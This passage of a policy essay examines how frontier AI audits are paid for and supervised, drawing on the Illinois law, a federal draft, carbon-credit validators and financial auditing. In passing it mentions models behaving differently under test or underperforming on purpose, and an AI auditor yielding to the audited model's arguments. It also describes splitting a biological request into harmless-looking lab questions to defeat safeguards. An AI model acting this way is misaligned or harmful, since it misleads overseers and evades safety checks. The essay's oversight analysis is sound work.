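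Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say it covers compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks. Levi and colleagues extend it to the developer's obligations under the law in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditors examine "model risks and mitigations", which might mean testing models. DLA Piper quotes the law's own words, so the narrow reading is probably right. An auditor would then mainly check a company against a document the company wrote, although the law specifies which subjects the document must cover.

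*IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) requires a developer releasing a new model to publish a report that includes the extent of "any involvement" by outside evaluators in assessing its risks. The wording suggests that a developer could report no involvement, so Illinois apparently does not require outside testing of the model, although it does require an outside audit of the company every year.

#### Independence and access

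Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring. This would rule out an auditor that owned shares in its client, but presumably not the audit fee, because the same law requires the developer to retain the auditor. The CDM's conflict-of-interest rules had the same gap. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Financial auditors have had generally accepted standards for decades, but the companies that signed the accord are only now starting to agree on theirs.

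The formal rules seem to give auditors fairly good access. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer may set security and confidentiality requirements. Some are unavoidable, since an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for model thieves, but they could slow an audit, for example by letting the auditor read files only in a supervised room.

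#### What the state sees

The auditor's report goes first to the developer, which may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Within 30 days, the developer sends the redacted version to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency and publishes a redacted copy with a summary. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it.

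DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives any state body the right to see the full report, so the officials who enforce the law may see only what the audited company chose to leave in. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. That duty would make little sense if nobody could ever demand the report, and the Attorney General might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in the parts the company removed.

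The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have an audit done. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest to which the audits apply. They are trivial for the largest developers, which might worry more about a public lawsuit over safety.

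Illinois can charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. It could have collected the money for audits the same way and hired the auditors itself, but it left developers to hire and pay their own. It also did not create a licence for auditors. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. This is sensible, but a firm that had spent a year helping a client prepare would be in an awkward position if it then carried out the official audit.

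### A federal licence for auditors

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed much closer supervision of the auditors. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would require large frontier developers to retain an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft would also establish CAISI by law within the Commerce Department.

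To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would check that developers corrected their faults, and how it would keep up with new technology. The director would have to find every part of the plan adequate and find that the firm had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

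A firm whose customers are all AI developers might struggle to show that it is independent of the industry. The draft would require auditors to report their funding sources and revenue, but it does not forbid fees from developers. It leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to later regulations. Those could, for example, limit the share of its income that a firm may take from one client, or they could require only disclosure, which might allow a firm to earn almost all its income from a single developer.

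The developer would choose among the licensed firms, each with its own approved methods. Developers would probably notice if one firm's methods were easier to satisfy than another's. Under the draft, the director would set minimum requirements for all audits, so how much developers could shop around would depend on how demanding those requirements were.

#### Judging whether precautions are adequate

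Under the draft, an auditor would have to decide whether a developer followed its own framework and whether its precautions were good enough. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditor would have to consider the probability and size of each.

One natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *H* the harm from a catastrophe and *q* its probability, the precautions are adequate when

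*B* > *q* × *H*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is expected to bring benefits of $20 billion and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if *q*, the probability of the catastrophe, is below 2%, because the expected harm is then less than $20 billion. Nobody can measure the probability of such an event that precisely, so two competent auditors could easily reach different verdicts. One might estimate *q* at 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, and pass the model, while the other estimates 3%, which makes it $30 billion, and fails it. The developer would know much more about the model than either auditor.

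The auditor would also have to estimate the benefits, which is a strange job for a safety specialist. A developer that expects enormous benefits from its models could justify enormous risks under this definition. Unlike the accord, though, the draft requires someone outside the company to give an opinion on the question. The auditor must give a separate opinion for each category of catastrophic risk, so it could not ignore biological weapons because the client had asked only about hacking.

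#### Reports and follow-up

The auditor would send its report directly to the director, who could also demand the unredacted report and supporting material. The developer would have to give the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose narrowly tailored security rules, but the auditor would have to describe any material limit on its access in the report. The lead auditor would sign a statement that the report was accurate, that nothing material was missing and that the firm had no conflict of interest.

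Auditors would have duties between audits. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to tell the director. The developer would then have seven days to respond and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the developer, its own client, to the Attorney General within seven days.

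The director could also order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, except that the developer would again obtain the audit, and the draft does not require a different firm to carry it out.

The public would learn little from these audits. The draft exempts audit reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, and its rules on public versions cover the developer's framework, not the audit. The federal regulator could see everything but would not have to publish any of it. Illinois would publish a redacted report, though it might never see the full one. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

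#### Penalties and immunity

A developer that failed to hire an auditor, refused access or misled the director in its own follow-up report would face a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A 30-day refusal could cost $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeated violation.

The main penalty for auditors would be losing their licences. The director would have to revoke a firm's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed significantly from the plan, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions. Read literally, the last condition would require the director to revoke the licence of a careful auditor that a developer had deceived.

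The draft is much more lenient about lawsuits. A licensed auditor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, unless somebody proved wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury. That would take "clear and convincing" proof, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. A negligent auditor would owe the victims nothing, and nobody could sue an auditor over property damage alone. Obernolte and Trahan presumably feared that no firm would take the work otherwise, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor. But the immunity removes a reason to be careful, and leaves more of the deterrence to a regulator that does not yet have these powers.

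The scheme would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor and would then need audits every six months, which leaves time for about four rounds. The draft is inconsistent about this frequency, since one clause treats audits more than once a year as exceptional. The draft also contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so the scheme might replace the Illinois audits.

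Virginia is considering a similar system. DLA Piper reports that a new law there directs state officials to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect they would have.

### Tests by governments

Governments also test models themselves, with public money. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that CAISI, which already exists but lacks the legal basis proposed in the draft, had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Microsoft signed a parallel, deliberately broader agreement with the British government's AI Security Institute on the same day as its American one. Microsoft is not one of the accord's six signatories, so a company can agree to government testing without having promised to hire an auditor.

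In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for government tests of AI models. Federal experts can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, according to Newsday (2026). Government testers do not need a fee from the developer, but they do need its consent under this framework, and a company that disliked the results could decline the next time.

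In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and settled on a voluntary framework, but the government has kept the details private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. They have reason to be, because they may one day have to meet expectations that they have never seen and that their largest competitors helped to shape.

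On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government should review frontier models but objects to a confidential process. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since publishing test questions on biological weapons would help both terrorists and developers who wanted to train their models to pass. This reasoning does not apply to the basic terms of testing, such as how long the testers have, which version of a model they receive, and whether they may publish a finding the developer dislikes.

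If Congress adopted the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, CAISI would both test models and license the private auditors, so it could compare its results with theirs. If an auditor had approved a developer's precautions and CAISI's tests showed that those precautions failed, the director could order another audit or revoke the auditor's licence. However, under the draft's secrecy rules, the public might never see the faulty report.

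## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluators

AI developers hire their own auditors, as carbon project developers did, but AI audits won't necessarily fail in the same way. Many properties of an AI model are easier to test than a wind farm's additionality. However, AI evaluators have far fewer potential clients than CDM validators had.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from audits of food, consumer products, aircraft, company accounts and computer security. They want outside auditors to examine whole AI companies, with access to confidential information. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, although much of what they report about current evaluations is unflattering.

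### Six points of comparison

| | CDM validators | AI evaluators | The AI case looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The project developer, which had to hire one | The AI developer, which can often do without one | Riskier |
| Number of clients | Many, for the largest firms | A handful of leading developers | Riskier |
| Access to evidence | Developer's documents and site visits | Developer controls the model and the records | Riskier before release, safer afterwards |
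| Repeating the result | Possible for a meter reading, not for additionality | Possible for most tests, not for judgements about risk | Safer |
| Review by a regulator | The Board accredited validators and screened their requests | Very little so far | Riskier |
| Cost to the client of a false approval | Usually nothing | Accidents, lawsuits and lost customers | Safer, except for harm to outsiders |

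A CDM validator could block a bad project by refusing to approve it. AI developers, by contrast, mostly take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some contracts have kept even the evaluator's identity secret. But AI evaluators depend less on fees than validators did, because philanthropists pay for part of the work and governments do some of it themselves.

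The small number of AI developers is a more serious problem. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) applies a theory about auditors and other "gatekeepers" in financial markets to AI. An auditor with many clients has reason to protect its reputation, because one dishonest report could cost it more business than the report brings in. This incentive can fail if one client pays a large share of the fees, or if nobody can tell afterwards that the auditor was wrong.

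Independence rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with six AI clients paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need seven such clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work. But having many clients did not prevent deficient audits in the CDM, where validators could also win business through a reputation for leniency.

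AI developers also control access to their next model, which evaluators may want more than money. An evaluator funded entirely by charity may still soften a report if it fears the developer will shut it out. CDM project developers had less of this power, since a validator that was shut out of one dam could find work at another.

Before a model's release, the developer decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. After release, outside checks become easier, and cheaper than inspecting a hydro plant, because anyone with an account can test the public version without warning the developer.

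Evaluators can also save a model's answers and let someone else score them, or run the same test again. This is their biggest advantage over the validators, who had no such test for additionality. But developers change their models often, so an accurate result can become misleading within days or weeks. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, or underperform on purpose.

No regulator yet inspects frontier AI evaluators the way the Board inspected validators, and experience with other mandatory AI audits is discouraging. New York City requires bias audits of software that employers use to select staff. In December 2025 the state's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had found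 one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible problems in the same group.

The European Union requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares the published reports and finds that auditors used inconsistent methods and varied widely in how thoroughly they examined AI systems. CDM validators, by contrast, had a common manual from late 2008.

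The last difference favours AI. A developer that sold worthless carbon credits usually kept the money, but an AI developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers. It therefore has some reason to want an accurate evaluation, though less than the public does. In an invented example, releasing a model a month early earns its developer $100 million but carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The developer's expected loss is $20 million, so it expects to profit from releasing early, even though the expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $520 million.

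### The case against letting developers pay

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that competition between evaluators would lower standards because developers could choose the most lenient one. Weil compares evaluators to the credit rating agencies, which lost their credibility in the 2008 financial crisis.

The usual reply is that the government can license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that are too lenient. The federal draft took this approach, and Weil reports that its successor, the FRONTIER Act, does too. Connecticut has also created a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers. Weil answers that a regulator would need enough expertise to second-guess the evaluators and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a regulator would have much less reason to rely on private evaluators.

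Evidence from aviation partly supports this worry. Brundage and colleagues describe how the American aviation regulator came to let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from management. The case shows how far a regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees, although Boeing was certifying its own work, which is a weaker arrangement than an outside audit.

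Defenders of private evaluation often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which manufacturers pay to test their products and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. Weil answers that UL built its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money if it approved a product that burned down a building. Weil adds that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so manufacturers gain customers from a rigorous test. An AI model may instead harm third parties, for example through a cyberattack, without endangering the company that uses it.

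The argument is strongest for catastrophes, because a lenient evaluator could have a clean record for years. Suppose one evaluator's approvals carry a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and a lenient rival's carry 1%. After ten years, the careful evaluator has a 99% chance of having had no disaster, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. Their records would probably look identical, so the concern for reputation that disciplines ordinary auditors would provide little protection.

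#### Insurance instead of audits

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurers judge the risk. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the claims. It could hire the same specialists an evaluator would, and charge developers more if their systems were hard to examine. Weil models this on the car insurance industry, which funds its own safety ratings because insurers pay for accidents.

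Critics object that insurers have no history of AI disasters to base prices on. Weil replies that insurers covered the first satellites without a record of past losses, and that they can set cautious prices where evidence is thin. A catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for is a harder problem. Weil accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake in that case than a paid auditor, and wants public supervision of such risks to continue, with insurers required to disclose their assessments.

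This is a large gap, since laws like the one in Illinois focus on catastrophic risks. Weil argues that many precautions against smaller losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. That seems right for a model that breaks into computer systems, because minor break-ins produce claims. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where the insurer may not see any small accidents before a catastrophe.

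Brundage and colleagues share much of Weil's concern. They point out that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough, because the evaluator may still hope for more work. They list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible funders, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. Stan notes that the December commitment by six companies to hire auditors is still voluntary. It also keeps the arrangement Brundage and colleagues wanted to move away from.

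### The case for tolerating it under real supervision

Companies often pay outsiders to find their faults. In penetration testing, for example, a company hires experts to attack its computer systems and report how they got in. A test that finds nothing is of little use if a criminal breaks in a month later. AI developers have similar reasons to want accurate results, since they need to know whether a safeguard works before users try to get around it.

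This argument is sound for a private report but weaker once a regulator or customer relies on the report, because the developer may want to know about a fault without wanting anyone else to know. When the same test informs both the developer and outsiders, the evaluator may feel free to write a frank memo to the engineers but feel pressure to publish a gentler summary. Desai argues that an evaluator must be able to defend its evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the scope.

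Financial auditing is the best example of a field in which clients pay their auditors but an outside body supervises them. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the results. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could set standards, inspect work and revoke accreditation.

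The PCAOB's own record is mixed. In its 2022 and 2023 inspections of the four largest firms, 26% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. That is a high failure rate after two decades of supervision, though it doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% in 2024 and fell to 8% in 2025.

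Inspections may have made the auditors better, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. The blog post puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. It suggests that the regulator, the PCAOB, has become more lenient, because the Trump administration replaced nearly all of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026). That could explain Ernst & Young's improvement, but all four firms improved at once. The PCAOB cannot publish the draft findings that might show which explanation is right.

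Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the US audit regulator took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. Supervision can weaken when a government changes its mind, even if the law stays the same. If AI developers paid their evaluators and inspectors were the only check on that conflict of interest, the system would be exposed to the same risk.

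Checking a sample of evaluations takes fewer people than doing them all, so supporters can still answer Weil's point that a regulator able to supervise evaluators could do the evaluations itself. The PCAOB examined about 64 audits at each large firm, a small fraction of the firms' work. Supervision may also help honest evaluators compete. An auditor of technology companies argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. The writer has an interest in that outcome, but Gujarat's underpriced audits suggest undercutting is a real risk.

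#### The shortage of qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. At the start of 2026 METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Strict independence rules could exclude so many people that the remaining evaluators would be impartial but not skilled enough.

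The shortage is a good reason to relax some rules. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would let a recent employee of a developer do a narrow technical task on an audit team but not lead the team. They also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills. But the shortage is a poor argument for having developers pay their auditors, because a regulator or an industry fund could pay the same people to do the same work.

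A shortage of experts would affect supervision as well as audits, because inspectors need skills similar to those of auditors. Accrediting more firms would not create more experts, just as it did not under the CDM. If AI audits become compulsory for many companies at once, large accounting firms can probably supply enough people to check whether a developer follows its procedures, but they may find it much harder to supply people who can tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

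### One evaluation under four reforms

In an invented example, a developer hires an evaluator to test a new model for ten kinds of danger, including help with biological weapons. For each danger, the evaluator makes 200 attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Under the developer's rule, the safeguards pass if no more than 5% of attempts succeed.

In the biology test, 14 attempts (7%) produce answers that look useful to an attacker. The developer argues that six of them are too vague to matter. The evaluator agrees, reports eight successes (4%) and passes the model. The evaluation has three other faults:

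- Nobody on the team has worked with pathogens. A specialist would have split the task into harmless-looking laboratory questions and succeeded much more often.
- The developer supplied a version of the model with an extra filter that it later removed from the public release.
- The evaluator concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable because an attacker would still need laboratory skills. Other experts might disagree.

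#### Assignment by a third party

If a regulator had chosen the evaluator, the developer could not replace it next time for counting all 14 answers, so the evaluator would have less reason to give in to the developer. It would also be better able to insist on testing the version the public would use.

Having the regulator assign evaluators would not ensure that a team included a biologist, and a simple lottery could make the problem worse by choosing a firm that specialises in hacking to assess a biological risk. The regulator would have to match evaluators to risks. If only three firms had the right skills, the developer would keep meeting the same ones, and their staff might still hope for jobs at the developer.

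Some of the CDM Accreditation Panel's objections to central hiring would matter less for AI. A regulator would have to assign evaluators to a few dozen models a year, compared with more than a thousand CDM requests. But developers would have a new and reasonable objection to giving their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. The regulator could let them reject a firm for stated security reasons, as long as they could not use this to reject every strict firm.

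#### Pooled fees

All developers could pay into a fund that gives each evaluator a fixed fee. This would achieve little if developers still chose their evaluators, because an evaluator would need to be chosen again to earn the next fee. Pooled fees therefore work best when evaluators are assigned to developers. A fixed fee would also end bargaining over the price, and a generous one could pay for a biologist.

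However, the evaluator might keep the extra money. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. A pool would also leave the developer in control of access to the model, so the evaluator would not detect the extra filter.

Even an evaluator with no money at stake might have accepted the developer's argument about the six vague answers. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI model audited another's decisions in 150 borderline cases. When the audited model could not respond, the auditor did not wrongly approve any of 25 decisions. When the audited model could respond, the auditor dropped a correct objection about 12% of the time without any new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%.

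This experiment was small and appeared on a blog, and an auditor with a true error rate of 12% throughout would still get all 25 cases right by luck about 4% of the time. AI models also may not respond to persuasion as people do. But the result suggests a useful rule for human evaluators too, that they record what evidence would answer an objection before they hear the developer's explanation. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a chance to correct factual errors, with their comments kept on record. The rule would help evaluators tell such corrections from more flattering descriptions of the same facts.

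#### Repeat testing by a second team

A second team now repeats two of the ten tests, chosen at random. It has a 20% chance of picking the biology test. If the evaluator distorted one test result in each of five evaluations, the team's chance of picking at least one of the distorted tests would rise to 67%.

Suppose the second team makes 200 new attempts and finds 14 successes, or 7%, against the 4% that the evaluator reported. The gap would prove little, because chance would produce one at least this large nearly one time in five even if both teams were honest and the true rate were the same. The Gujarat researchers could reduce such noise by averaging many readings per auditor, but an AI evaluator may test only a few frontier models a year.

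A better method is to have the second team score the model's answers, as saved by the evaluator, without knowing the first scores. Both teams would then judge the same 200 answers, so luck in the model's responses could not explain the gap. They might still honestly disagree about whether six answers were dangerous, but a pattern of disagreements in which the evaluator nearly always favoured its clients would be much harder to excuse.

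Repeat testing would reveal that the first team lacked a biologist only if the second team was better qualified and free to try its own methods rather than repeat the first team's attempts. It would reveal the extra filter if the second team opened an ordinary account and tested the public release, but not if the developer supplied the same special version again.

Developers could also make an honest evaluator look wrong. If a developer improved its safeguards using the first team's attempts, the second team would succeed less often, and the first would seem to have exaggerated the danger. Linking pay to agreement, as in Gujarat, would then penalize the first team for helping to improve the safeguards. To prevent this, the developer would have to preserve the version it originally supplied so that the second team could test it.

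#### Published inspections with graded penalties

Finally, a regulator could inspect the evaluator's files and publish what it finds. Inspection is the most reliable way to discover that nobody on the team knew biology. An inspector would also notice if the evaluator had never checked whether the tested version matched the public one. The inspector would easily spot the six reclassified answers if the evaluator had written down its scoring rules in advance, but would find them much harder to spot without those rules.

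Graded penalties would let the regulator respond to each fault separately. It could bar the evaluator from biological tests until the firm hired a specialist, make the firm repeat the evaluation at its own expense because it had not checked the version, and reserve full suspension for deliberate misreporting. The CDM Board had few such options before 2010. Graded penalties matter even more for AI, because suspending one of two or three qualified firms could leave developers with nobody to hire.

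Published results would help customers decide which evaluators to trust. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a related disclosure for each evaluation, including how the evaluators were paid, what their contracts barred them from doing and who reviewed their work. Langenbucher would combine published testing methods with short certificates or scores for individual systems. Disclosure is inexpensive, but it works only if somebody acts on it, and developers may use published results to find the most lenient evaluator.

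Inspections are also slow. The PCAOB did not publish the results of its 2025 inspections of the largest firms until August 2026. By the time a similar report on the hypothetical evaluation appeared, the developer might have replaced the model. The regulator could still punish the evaluator and deter others, but it would not have protected anyone from that model.

| Fault in the evaluation | Assignment | Pooled fees | Repeat testing | Published inspections |
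|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six answers rescored to suit the client | Reduces the motive | Reduce the motive if combined with assignment | Likely to catch it if selected | Catch it if the scoring rules were written first |
| No biologist on the team | Misses it unless skills are matched | Miss it, but can fund one | Catches it only with a better team | Catch it |
| Extra filter on the tested version | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it by testing the public version | Catch the failure to check |
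| Judgement that the risk is acceptable | Removes some bias | Remove some bias | Adds a second opinion | Check the reasoning, not the answer |

Repeat testing and inspections complement each other because repeat testing checks an evaluator's results, while inspections check its people and methods. Assigning evaluators makes both more effective by giving them less reason to hide faults. Pooled fees add the least by themselves.

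None of the four can show whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Experts can agree that 7% of attempts succeed and still disagree about whether that is too many, just as two validators could agree on a dam's costs and disagree about whether it needed the credits. An evaluator is not obviously the right person to decide this, whoever pays it. Some proposals would have the government set a limit on the risk from developers and have evaluators measure whether they stay below it. The choice would be no easier, but the public could hold the government responsible for it.
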